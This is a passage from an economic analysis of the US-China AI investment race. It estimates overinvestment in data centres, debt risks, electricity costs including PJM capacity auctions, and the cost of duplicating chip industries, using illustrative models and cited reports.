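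The waste is therefore greater when demand is less elastic, meaning that customers respond less to lower prices. Rungcharoenkitkul chose his model's numerical values to fit company accounts and disclosed deals. In what he calls a conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount. With less elastic demand, they invest about three times the efficient amount.

If investment is 1.5 times the efficient level, a third of it is excess, and if it is three times that level, two-thirds is. Of the $785 billion that Moody's expected the American companies to invest, the excess would be about $262 billion in the first case and $523 billion in the second. Both figures are illustrations, because the model describes the whole boom, not a single year's spending.

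Neither figure measures the cost of rivalry between the United States and China. In the model, the excess third comes from competition between companies, and American companies would overinvest for the same reasons if the country had no foreign rival.

### Debt, circular deals and the cost of a bust

Companies are paying for more of their data-centre investment with borrowed money. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell by 70 percent in a year, to $62 billion over the latest four quarters. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after running costs and capital spending. City News Service reports that JPMorgan expects the world's AI giants to raise $450 billion from investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026.

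Debt makes a collapse more damaging because a firm that cannot repay may have to sell its equipment quickly. AI hardware is specialised, so the most likely buyers are other AI companies, which would probably be short of cash at the same time. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, the losses from these forced sales grow with debt. The race also makes a collapse more likely, because firms rush to invest before they know how much customers will pay. The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust* quotes his warning that a larger boom is "both more likely to disappoint and more damaging when it does".

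Circular financing adds to the risk. In a typical deal, a chipmaker buys a stake in an AI developer, which commits to buying its chips for several years, so some of the chipmaker's money comes back as revenue. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,246 AI firms and found that 55 percent of the money invested in them from 2021 to 2025, by deal value, came from other AI firms. Only 16 percent of the deals between AI firms involved an investor that also had a commercial relationship with the firm it invested in, but these made up 46 percent of the deals' total value. The 46 percent figure may be too high, because the study counted the full value of a deal even if only one of several investors had such a relationship.

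These deals can make sense for the companies involved. A supplier can see how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing, so it may judge the investment better than a bank could. But the deals make it harder for outsiders to tell how much revenue comes from independent customers. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* also warns that companies disclose the terms poorly and may pledge the same asset to several lenders.

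In the annual report's contest model, the industry's revenue could fall short of its capital spending and debt payments if AI raises productivity by only half as much as hoped and some of the financing disappears. The report compares the boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s, all of which ended in recessions. These cases show that investors can put too much money into a useful technology, but they do not show how often investment booms end badly, because the list includes only famous busts.

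Much of what investors would lose in a bust is not a resource cost. When a bankrupt company sells its servers cheaply, the buyer gains much of what the seller loses. The resource costs come from idle equipment and from workers who lose their jobs as lending contracts. The rivalry between the two states is responsible only for the risk it adds. In an invented example, if a bust would cost $1 trillion in lost output and the rivalry raised its probability from 20 to 22 percent, the expected cost of the added risk would be $20 billion.

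### How much the rivalry between states adds

Moody's expects the American companies to spend about six times as much as the Chinese ones, but this gap is weak evidence about whether the two countries are racing. In the simple contest described earlier, each side spends in proportion to the value it places on the prize, so the United States would outspend China sixfold if it valued leadership in AI six times as much.

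Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* describes Microsoft, Amazon and Google as raising their investment in response to one another, each defending its share of a cloud market then worth $250 billion a year. This is a venture capital firm's interpretation of their behaviour, not a measurement. It fits the argument in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that a cloud company that stops investing may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. Those customers would be much more likely to go to another American company than to Alibaba or Tencent.

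Companies such as OpenAI invoke China when they ask Washington for favourable policies, but the statements to investors that Fitzgerald quotes from Amazon and Alphabet are about customers, cash and capacity. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Both kinds of statement serve the companies' interests, but executives have more reason to be careful with investors, who can sue if a company misleads them about why it is spending their money.

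In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. The release was something like a test of why American companies were investing so much. If they had been investing only because they thought frontier AI required enormous computing power, they might have cut their plans. Instead, Vanguard shows hyperscalers' capital spending rising from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026.

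That increase is compatible with fear of China but doesn't show that China caused it. Spending had already grown by 56 percent in 2024, before DeepSeek's release, and cheaper AI can attract enough new customers to increase the total computing power needed. Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) suggests that a low-cost competitor could reduce the rewards of innovation or push firms to race harder to stay at the front. Even in the second case, companies might be reacting to DeepSeek as a commercial competitor, as they would to a cheap rival from France. The evidence lacks a comparison with what they would have spent if DeepSeek had not released its model.

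Customer demand explains a large part of the spending. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion, and revenue from Microsoft's Azure cloud service rose 48 percent to $33.2 billion, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. In China, Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services grew 53 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*.

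Some of that demand comes from AI developers that rent computing power to train frontier models, often with money from the companies they rent it from. Not all cloud revenue would therefore continue under mutual restraint, but that revenue and investors' hopes of future profits do show that a commercial motive exists. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* calculates that the investment would be rational if companies expected productivity in the AI sector to rise by about 170 percent. That calculation relies on strong assumptions about market power and the probability of a boom, but it can explain the spending without a Chinese threat.

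The rivalry can reduce investment by Chinese companies. BOFIT describes computing power as scarce in China because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of advanced chips or the machines that make them. 饶 reported that in November 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said the company might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and investment because of changing rules on computing power around the world. If export controls kept Chinese capex 20 percent below what it would otherwise have been, China would have spent $175 billion in 2026 without them, instead of $140 billion. In a total of US and Chinese capex, that $35 billion reduction would offset much of any increase on the American side, but it would not be a saving, because China would lose whatever the data centres would have produced.

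No one has measured how much capital spending is caused by the race. The table applies three possible shares to a combined $940 billion of spending. The last column shows how much the rivalry would have to raise the value of winning to produce each share, using the simplest contest model, in which spending rises in proportion to the prize.

| Race-driven share (illustrative) | Race-driven spending per year | Required increase in the value of winning |
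|---|---|---|
| 5% | $47 billion | 5% |
| 15% | $141 billion | 18% |
| 30% | $282 billion | 43% |

The evidence favours the low end of the table, though it is too weak to establish a share of even 5 percent. Direct government purchases are far too small to produce the larger figures. The Pentagon's $1.8 billion request for AI funding in 2024 equals about 0.2 percent of the $785 billion that the six American companies were expected to spend in 2026. Most of the effect would have to come from companies expecting benefits such as lighter regulation or government support for the winner. Those expectations could plausibly add several percent to the value of winning. A 30 percent share would require them to add 43 percent, and nothing in the companies' accounts or their reported reasons for investing suggests an effect that large.

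A share of 15 percent or more would be more plausible if internal documents showed that boards had approved data centres because officials promised to protect their companies from losses in a race with China. Even then, the dollar figures in the table would overstate the waste, because they include scarcity profits and assets that ordinary customers could use.

### Why an agreement could save more than the rivalry caused

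An agreement between the two governments could also restrain competition among American companies. If Microsoft alone cut its frontier training, Google or Amazon could take its customers. A limit on all of them would remove that danger, so they could cut spending that was unrelated to China.

Suppose that 20 percent of the $940 billion in capital spending, or $188 billion, pays for developing frontier models, and that an agreement would halve that $188 billion. The agreement would save $94 billion a year. If the rivalry between the two states caused only 5 percent of capital spending, or $47 billion, the agreement would save twice as much as the rivalry had cost. Both percentages are illustrative, and the saving would be smaller if companies moved the money into data centres for existing models.

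The agreement would not remove all of the overinvestment in Rungcharoenkitkul's model either. A limit on frontier models would still let companies compete to build too much capacity for office software or online shopping. Removing all of the overinvestment would require something closer to a cap on investment, and governments would then have to decide how much capacity customers needed.

The savings would also take time to arrive. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, along with $152 billion of leases that had not yet started and other obligations. Not all of that is for frontier AI, and the company might be able to renegotiate some of it. But if it had to pay suppliers for chips it no longer wanted, the agreement would save resources only if the suppliers stopped making them.

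### What the two countries pay for twice

Training similar models in parallel duplicates spending, because American and Chinese companies each pay for computing power to reach much the same abilities. BOFIT cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that Chinese models are about seven months behind the leading American ones.

The cost of this duplication is smaller than the price of the computers. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers that last three years, uses them for six months to train a model and then rents them to customers. The training uses up one-sixth of the servers' life, or about $1.7 billion, so only that amount, plus electricity and staff, could count as duplicated.

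Even so, most duplication probably occurs within each country. Several American companies train similar models in competition with one another, and so do Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in China. Better relations between the two governments would not lead Google to use Microsoft's models instead of training its own. Some repeated work is also valuable. Chinese developers who were short of chips found ways to make models cheaper to run. Many of these developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and four of the five best such models come from China, according to BOFIT. A company anywhere that builds on one of them does not have to pay to repeat the original training.

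Data-centre capacity that serves paying customers is mostly not duplicated. Data centres in Shanghai and Virginia may run nearly identical models, but they handle different requests, and a single country serving both groups of customers would need roughly as many chips in total. Capacity is duplicated when it stands idle because both countries built it for the same customers. For example, Alibaba plans to expand its worldwide data-centre capacity to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032, but some of the foreign customers it hopes to win will choose Amazon or Google instead.

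### The argument that China invests too little

An article in Caixin Global argues that the real danger for China is underinvestment. AI creates far more value than its developers can charge for, because the benefits spread to the companies and workers who use it. Private investors ignore these benefits and so invest too little. In the United States, the article says, a stock market bubble makes up for this by giving companies money that careful investors would withhold. China has no such bubble, and its companies also face export controls, weak consumer demand and low wages that make automation less attractive. The article therefore calls for the state to finance computing centres, while accepting that some will be redundant.

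If this is right, some race-driven spending is useful even though companies or governments do it for the wrong reason. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, companies spend too much when they are trying to take revenue from one another, while in the Caixin article they spend too little when others receive the benefits. Which error is larger depends on how much users gain beyond what they pay, and the article contains no estimate of that gain to compare with the 50 percent excess in the BIS paper.

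The short life of AI chips also weakens the bubble argument. Canals and railways could carry traffic for decades after their investors lost money, whereas servers that last three years give later users much less time to benefit. The case for more investment is strongest where customers would use the capacity straight away, such as a factory that wants to run an existing model but cannot get the chips. It is weak for training another model that does much the same as one already available.

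## Electricity demand and who pays for it

Besides chips, a data centre needs power plants and power lines, which other customers on the same grid may help pay for. Households are therefore more likely to notice the cost of AI in their electricity bills than anywhere else, although much of the extra money they pay goes to the owners of existing power plants.

### From a chip order to a power bill

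AI chips add to electricity demand once companies install them in data centres. A cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40–50 billion per gigawatt (GW) of capacity, including the computers, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). In 2025, cooling and other equipment added about 30 percent to the power drawn by the computers in the United States and 47 percent in China.

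A data centre's capacity is the most power it can draw at once, but its bill depends on how much electricity it uses over time. One gigawatt of capacity running at full power all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). At 70 percent of full power, it would use about 6.1 TWh. The IEA's figures imply only about 50 percent, or roughly 4.3 TWh, partly because operators fill their buildings with servers gradually. Assuming 70 percent when converting announced gigawatts to annual use will therefore overstate electricity use by more than 40 percent.

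A company can build a data centre in one or two years, but a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, and a new gas turbine takes about five years to arrive. Developers respond by reserving more capacity than they need and by applying at several sites. Large customers in Texas, about three-quarters of them data centres, had requested 63 GW of grid connections by December 2024 and more than 230 GW by January 2026, compared with the state's record demand of 85 GW.

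Regulators approve tariffs, which divide the cost of power plants and power lines among customers. Under these tariffs, a data centre might pay for everything built to serve it, or other customers might pay for some of it.

### How much of the demand comes from AI

Spencer and Singh give these figures for data centres of all kinds. The 2030 figures are the IEA's central projection.

| | United States | China | World |
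|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, 2025 | 52 GW | 28 GW | 114 GW |
| Capacity, 2030 | 100 GW | 67 GW | 226 GW |
| Electricity use, 2025 | 224 TWh | 117 TWh | 485 TWh |
| Electricity use, 2030 | 426 TWh | 277 TWh | 945 TWh |

The IEA expects total US electricity use to grow by 420 TWh over five years (*The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*). The American increase of 202 TWh is about half that amount.

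AI-focused data centres, which contain large numbers of AI chips, are projected to use about 465 TWh of the world total in 2030. The IEA's slides *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) show electricity use by conventional data centres growing by 40 percent from 2025 to 2030. These figures imply that AI-focused centres used about 140 TWh in 2025, or 30 percent of the total, and will account for about 70 percent of the growth. Their share of use is probably higher in the United States and China, where companies train most frontier models. But companies also use these centres to answer customers' questions and write software for them, so most of this demand could continue under mutual restraint.

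### Real costs and higher prices

New power plants, power lines and fuel all consume resources. Spencer and Singh estimate that powering the world's data centres will require $0.5–1 trillion of investment by 2030, compared with $3.9 trillion for the data centres themselves. Pollution is also a cost, though electricity bills don't include it. The IEA expects emissions from generating data centres' electricity to double to about 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, which would be only about 2 percent of emissions from the world's power sector.

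Higher prices paid to existing plants, by contrast, are transfers, although they can hurt poor households badly.

### The PJM capacity auctions

PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, shows how large such transfers can be. Its territory includes the cluster of data centres in northern Virginia. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, on top of what they earn for generating electricity. It forecasts the peak, accepts offers from plants in an auction and pays all the accepted plants the same price.

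That price rose from $28.92 per megawatt (MW) per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. In July 2026, the auction for 2028/29 reached the regulatory cap of $325. PJM bought 138,318 MW at that price, for a total of $16.4 billion for the year (PJM, 2026). Customers will not pay exactly that amount, because some utilities own their plants or have already agreed prices with plant owners.

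Data centres caused $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion, according to Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. He told Utility Dive that they caused $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions. Phillips cautions in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that the July estimate was preliminary and that Bowring had argued for a separate auction for data centres.

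Most of the $6.3 billion is probably a transfer. A 1,000 MW plant that received $10.6 million for being available in 2024/25 would receive $119 million for the same service at the July price. New plants and upgrades supplied only 525 MW in the July auction, so they will earn about $62 million, or 0.4 percent of the $16.4 billion. Some of the rest may keep old plants from closing, which is valuable when capacity is short, but the auction figures don't show how much.

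High prices would normally attract new plants, which would shrink the transfer. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, explains why this has not happened. Permits and equipment are hard to get, and the auction guarantees a price for only one year, while a plant takes decades to pay for itself. Developers also don't know how many of the planned data centres will open. Yet PJM's customers are already paying for these planned data centres. Unbuilt data centres accounted for about 40 percent of the cost of the December 2025 auction, according to Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction*.

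### Household bills and local opposition

Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by 17 to 20 percent in 2025. The state's regulator called PJM's capacity prices "the main driver" of increases of $22.67 to $28.02 a month that June, according to theenergynewsbeat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*. The effect varies widely, even between utilities in the same state. Maryland's consumer advocate expected monthly bills in 2026/27 to rise by $2.50 for customers of one utility and, after credits, to fall by $3.36 for customers of another.

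Data centres explain only part of the recent price increases. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) puts the wholesale cost of power at $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up $38.34 from a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $11.11 of that cost through the capacity market, which explains at most 29 percent of the increase. Fuel costs and congested power lines also raised the price. Data centres probably contributed to both, but the $11.11 does not include those effects.

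Phillips reports that PJM's rules assign Maryland customers $2 billion of the capital cost of transmission lines built for data centres, most of which are in other states.

These bills have helped to turn people against data centres. The Brussels Times cites a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed building them, and reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. When a project is blocked, the company loses the planning work it abandons, and its customers receive services late. The company can still spend most of the money elsewhere, so the $130 billion is not a measure of waste.

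### Making data centres pay

In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Bowring told Utility Dive that they could not keep this promise under PJM's existing rules, because all customers buy capacity in the same auction. He wants data centres to bring their own generation or buy it in a separate auction under 15-year contracts.

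PJM has proposed a narrower remedy. Its July auction fell 6,831 MW short of the capacity it needs to meet its reliability standard, so it plans to buy up to that amount from new sources, with commitments of up to 15 years at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the grid, accepted the plan in September but suspended it for five months, mainly because PJM had not justified how it would divide the cost, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*. *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Energy Department then insisted that large electricity users, not households, must fund the generation they need. PJM's amended plan of 29 October would base each area's share of the cost on the growth of its large customers.

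Theenergynewsbeat calculates that buying the whole shortfall at the maximum price would cost about $1.38 billion a year, less than a quarter of the $6.3 billion that data centres added to the cost of the July auction. The comparison is rough, since new plants would also need income from selling electricity, but it suggests that paying for new capacity directly could cost far less than raising the price paid to every existing plant.

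Neither change has settled the matter. In November, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centres from the demand forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). Some companies are not waiting for new rules. Google will pay the energy company Voltus to assemble up to 100 MW from homes and businesses in PJM's territory (T&D World, *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments*).

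### When a large customer lowers bills

A new data centre can make electricity cheaper for everyone else if the grid has spare capacity. Suppose a grid spends $600 million a year on plants and lines, whatever its output, and sells 10 TWh. Those fixed costs add $60 to the price of each megawatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 1 TWh and the grid needs no new equipment, they add only $54.55. If the grid has to spend another $200 million a year on new equipment, they add $72.73. In this example, other customers pay more if the new equipment costs over $60 million a year, unless the data centre pays the excess.

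Spencer and Singh find some support for this in American data. From 2019 to 2024, states where electricity demand grew faster generally did not see larger price increases. In March 2026, traders in Texas agreed to sell power for delivery through to 2030 at roughly flat prices, so they seemed to expect enough new supply. Neither finding shows that data centres are harmless. The comparison of states does not control for fuel prices or subsidies, it can miss local price increases near clusters of data centres, and it ends before the worst of the PJM auctions.

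### China's different costs

China can absorb data centres more easily because its whole power system is growing faster. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that electricity demand in 2026 will grow by 5.5 percent in China and by close to 2 percent in the United States. The Brussels Times reports that China is also adding generating capacity much faster, and suggests that China may be able to connect data centres without a political fight. China's government plans computing and electricity together, and in August 2026 its main planning agency discussed integrating the two further, according to Caixin Global.

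*Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*, published by e-mc2.gr, reports that China's data centres run mainly on coal, whereas gas is the largest source for American ones. An extra terawatt-hour of demand may therefore cause more pollution in China, even if fast growth in supply means that it raises household bills less than in America. China can also waste money by building too much. Spencer and Singh note that senior officials, including President Xi Jinping, have warned against overinvestment in data centres, and that companies or authorities have cancelled many projects. When a state-backed plant or data centre stands idle, the loss is more likely to fall on public companies, banks and taxpayers than to appear in a capacity price.

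### What the race adds

The table shows roughly how much electricity the rivalry might add if the illustrative race-driven shares of data-centre investment (5, 15 and 30 percent) also applied to the growth in demand that the IEA expects between 2025 and 2030.

| Race-driven share (illustrative) | United States | China | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 TWh | 8 TWh | 18 TWh |
| 15% | 30 TWh | 24 TWh | 54 TWh |
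| 30% | 61 TWh | 48 TWh | 109 TWh |

The low case, which best fits the evidence on investment, is 18 TWh, or the output of about 2 GW of power plants running all year. The Chinese column is especially uncertain because export controls may have reduced the number of data centres China can fill with chips. Five percent of the IEA's worldwide emissions figure of 350 million tonnes is 17.5 million tonnes, and the two countries' share would be smaller.

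The same shares are a poor guide to electricity prices. PJM expects data centres to add 30 GW to its peak demand between 2024 and 2030, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. Removing 5 percent of that, or 1.5 GW, would leave most of the 6.8 GW shortfall, and the auction price would probably stay at its cap. Customers would get a more reliable grid, but their bills would fall little or not at all. Removing 30 percent, or 9 GW, would cover the shortfall and might lower the price for everyone. The rivalry's effect on bills could therefore be close to zero or very large, depending on how tight the market already is.

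### The cost of haste

Fear of a rival may raise costs more by making companies and officials hurry than by making them build more. A company that can wait for a grid connection shares the grid's backup plants with millions of other customers. One that can't wait may install its own gas generators, including extra ones in case some fail. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that reliable onsite gas power requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre's demand.

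Suppose the rivalry raises the generation built for data centres by 5 percent. If it also pushes a fifth of the original projects to install their own gas plants, with 30 to 70 percent more capacity than they would otherwise need, that adds another 6 to 14 percent. The extra capacity built in haste would then cost more than the generation for the additional data centres, even though it supports no additional computing. Buyers in a hurry also bid up the price of scarce turbines, for which orders rose 70 percent in 2025. Part of that price increase is a transfer to manufacturers.

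Officials can also rush approvals. Spencer and Singh describe federal efforts to speed up permits for data centres, and warn that fast-growing clusters can force grid operators to buy emergency generation. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* reports that US federal policy has helped to slow the closure of coal plants, which contributed to higher coal use in 2025. If officials waive an environmental or engineering review that would have found a serious problem, pollution or a grid failure may follow years later. But faster reviews are not always worse. PJM's proposal to connect large customers twice as fast would replace separate studies of power plants and data centres with a joint study, which could save money with or without a race.

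Officials justify speed at least partly by citing rivalry with China. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clearer rules for data centres that connect directly to power plants. Mondaq's *FERC Clears The Way For Co-Location* reports that Commissioner Rosner defended the order by referring to "trying to win the AI race". He mentioned American manufacturing and affordable energy in the same sentence, so the remark doesn't show that the race decided the case.

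Companies also have strong commercial reasons to hurry. If servers make up 65 percent of a $45 billion data centre and last three to six years, they lose about $5–10 billion of their value during a year's wait for power. Assuming gas plants cost $2.5 billion per gigawatt, the extra onsite capacity costs $0.75–1.75 billion. A company with its servers already in place would pay that to start a year earlier even if China had no AI industry. The rivalry is responsible only for haste beyond what this commercial motive explains, such as a coal plant kept open or a review cut short because officials feared losing to China.

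## Subsidies for separate chip industries

A second chip industry is less useful to ordinary customers than extra data centres or power lines, because much of it duplicates an existing one. If the United States and China trusted each other, each could import many of the chips and chipmaking tools that it now pays companies to make at home.

### Why a chip industry is expensive to copy

Chip factories, called fabs, print circuits onto silicon wafers. An advanced fab costs $10–20 billion to build, according to The Tech Portal's *India could announce $11Bn semiconductor fund to boost domestic chip manufacturing* (2026). *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that an advanced fab takes two to four years to finish and needs 3,000 to 6,000 staff.

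A fab also depends on suppliers in many countries for as many as 300 materials and more than 50 types of precision equipment. The hardest tool to copy is the machine that prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Practically all of these machines come from the Dutch company ASML, which invested $8 billion to bring the technology into production after decades of research in several countries. Each machine contains about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers, so a country that wants its own version has to replace many of those suppliers too.

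Producers also get better with practice. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) estimates a learning effect of around 22 percent from 2004–2019 chip prices, which by the usual definition means that the cost of a chip falls by 22 percent each time the total number produced doubles. Some of what producers learn crosses borders through customers, suppliers and engineers who work with several fabs. The paper found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

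### What splitting a market does to costs

A simple cost curve combines fixed costs with learning:

cost per chip = F/q + v(q/100)^(−0.36),

where F is the fixed cost, q is the number of chips a producer makes (in millions), and v is the running cost per chip at an output of 100 million. The exponent gives a 22 percent fall for each doubling. Suppose that F is $20 billion, v is $300 and customers want 100 million chips.

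| Producer | Chips made | Fixed cost per chip | Running cost per chip | Total per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single producer | 100 million | $200 | $300 | $500 |
| Each of two equal producers | 50 million | $400 | $385 | $785 |
| Larger of two unequal producers | 80 million | $250 | $325 | $575 |
| Smaller of two unequal producers | 20 million | $1,000 | $535 | $1,535 |

Splitting production equally between two producers raises the total cost of the chips from $50 billion to $78.5 billion. The second set of fixed costs accounts for $20 billion of the increase, and slower learning for the other $8.5 billion. With an unequal split, the smaller producer bears most of the burden, and its chips cost three times as much as a single producer's would.

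The example exaggerates the waste when the market is large. If customers need the output of ten fabs, building five in each country duplicates no buildings. The two countries still pay twice to develop the manufacturing process and tools, and for early mistakes. Growth in demand therefore makes a second industry less wasteful. According to the OECD, chip companies' sales grew by about 30 percent in 2024.

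### China's chip programmes

China's main national chip fund, the "Big Fund", raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China backs chipmakers as 'one team,' while Korean firms go it alone*. The total is 686.7 billion yuan, or about $100 billion. The money came from the finance ministry, state-owned companies and state banks.

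The Tech Portal mentions newer state-backed funds worth more than 150 billion yuan for advanced technology, though not only for chips. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) describes a $737 million chip fund that the insurer China Life is setting up. Chipmakers also receive tax relief, and local governments supply them with land, power and capital.

Beijing is also creating demand for Chinese chips. In June 2026, officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on data centres that would get at least 80 percent of their technology from Chinese suppliers (The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*). Most of that money should be counted as data-centre spending rather than chip subsidies.

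As with AI model training, some of the duplication is within China and has little to do with US policy. Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies* summarises research by Fang, Li and Lu showing that cities often copy one another's industrial policies, and that firms in the cities that copy have lower revenues, profits and productivity.

### America's chip programmes

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing grants and created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip production, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024). In 2025, Congress raised the credit to 35 percent for plants that open in 2026 or later. The credit has no fixed budget, so its cost depends on how much companies build. If all the spending on a $20 billion fab qualified, the credit would be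 worth $7 billion.

The act also created a research fund of about $10 billion. In July 2026, the US Department of Commerce announced plans to give seven companies up to $874 million, and in October it announced another $389 million for four companies (The Standard's *US to award US$389 million in R&D funds for power semiconductors*). That month it also redirected up to $955 million of an existing award to the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which was not new spending (ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips*).

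Tariffs support American chipmakers without appearing in a subsidy budget. In January 2025, the United States doubled its tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50 percent. An importer who keeps buying a $10 Chinese chip now pays $5 to the US Treasury, which is a transfer. If the importer switches to an American chip that costs $14 to make, the country uses $4 more in resources to get an equivalent chip.

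### Grants, loans and shares

Adding up grants, loans and share purchases exaggerates what governments give away, because they can get some of the money back. Suppose a government gives a chipmaker $10 billion in one of three ways:

| Form of support | Terms | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | No repayment | $10 billion |
| Ten-year loan | 2% interest when a bank would charge 5% | About $2.3 billion |
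| Shares | $10 billion for shares worth $7 billion | $3 billion |

The subsidy still differs from the resource cost. If the chipmaker spends the $10 billion on a fab whose output is worth $6 billion after running costs, the economy loses $4 billion in all three cases. The form of support determines how much of that loss falls on taxpayers.

Both governments now buy shares in chip companies. In August 2025, Washington agreed to take 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA va deveni acționar în patru companii private*. Sims's *US government takes 10% stake in Intel* reports that most of the money came from funds the government had already promised the company. Taxpayers therefore received shares for money that Intel would otherwise have received as a grant.

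The Chinese city of Hefei took shares in the memory-chip maker CXMT, and its state-owned investors financed about 80 percent of the company's first project in 2016. CXMT lost 21 billion yuan from 2023 to 2025, but in July 2026 it raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock market (City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash*). Hefei may well make a profit, but CXMT is a prominent success, so it is a poor guide to what the average fund will earn.

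Estimates of how heavily China subsidises chips depend on what they include. The OECD uses companies' accounts to add up grants, tax relief and the benefit of cheap loans. By this measure, subsidies to chip firms worldwide averaged just over 2 percent of revenue from 2005 to 2024, but reached nearly 10 percent for Chinese firms in 2021 and 2022. The OECD's database doesn't yet include cheap equity, the main form of support from China's Big Fund. An earlier OECD study, *Measuring distortions in international markets*, found that 21 large chip firms received more than $50 billion in support from 2014 to 2018, and that cheap loans and equity were especially large in one jurisdiction.

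Goldberg and colleagues find that China's chip subsidies are not exceptionally large for the size of its market. They infer subsidies from unusually low costs that have no other visible explanation, but their price data end in 2019, before the recent increase in support. In *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, Zhu and Guo examine more than 5,300 listed Chinese companies and argue that emerging industries rely increasingly on profits and equity instead of cheap credit. That weakens the case that cheap loans explain China's rise, but some of the equity comes from the state.

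### The 2021 estimate of full self-sufficiency

The best-known estimate of the cost of separate supply chains comes from Varas and colleagues (2021), in a study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. They imagined that each major region had its own firms at every stage of production and enough capacity to meet its 2019 consumption. They estimated the cost of building the missing factories and of 5 to 15 years of research to develop the missing designs, software and tools.

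Building all this would have cost $900–1,225 billion, including $350–420 billion for the United States and $175–250 billion for China. Running it would have cost another $45–125 billion a year. The range depends mainly on whether each region had one firm or three at each stage. If companies had passed on the whole cost, chip prices would have risen by 35 to 65 percent.

These figures are a poor estimate of what the AI race costs. They cover chips for cars and phones as well as AI, and they assume that the United States would stop buying from allies such as Taiwan and South Korea. The new factories would have equalled 40 percent of the world's existing capacity, far more than customers needed in 2019, but demand has since grown enough to absorb some of that excess. However, the study leaves out failed investments, which would raise the total.

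The sponsor also had an interest in the result. The study concludes that full self-sufficiency would be far too expensive but that a $50 billion programme of American incentives would be worthwhile, and the association's members stood to receive those incentives.

The study's comparison of individual fabs is more useful. Over ten years, an American fab costs 25 to 50 percent more than one in Asia, but larger Asian subsidies account for 40 to 70 percent of the difference. If an Asian fab costs $30 billion over the period and an American one costs 35 percent more, the gap is $10.5 billion. If subsidies account for half of that gap, the American fab uses only about $5 billion more in real resources.

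### What industrial policy costs China

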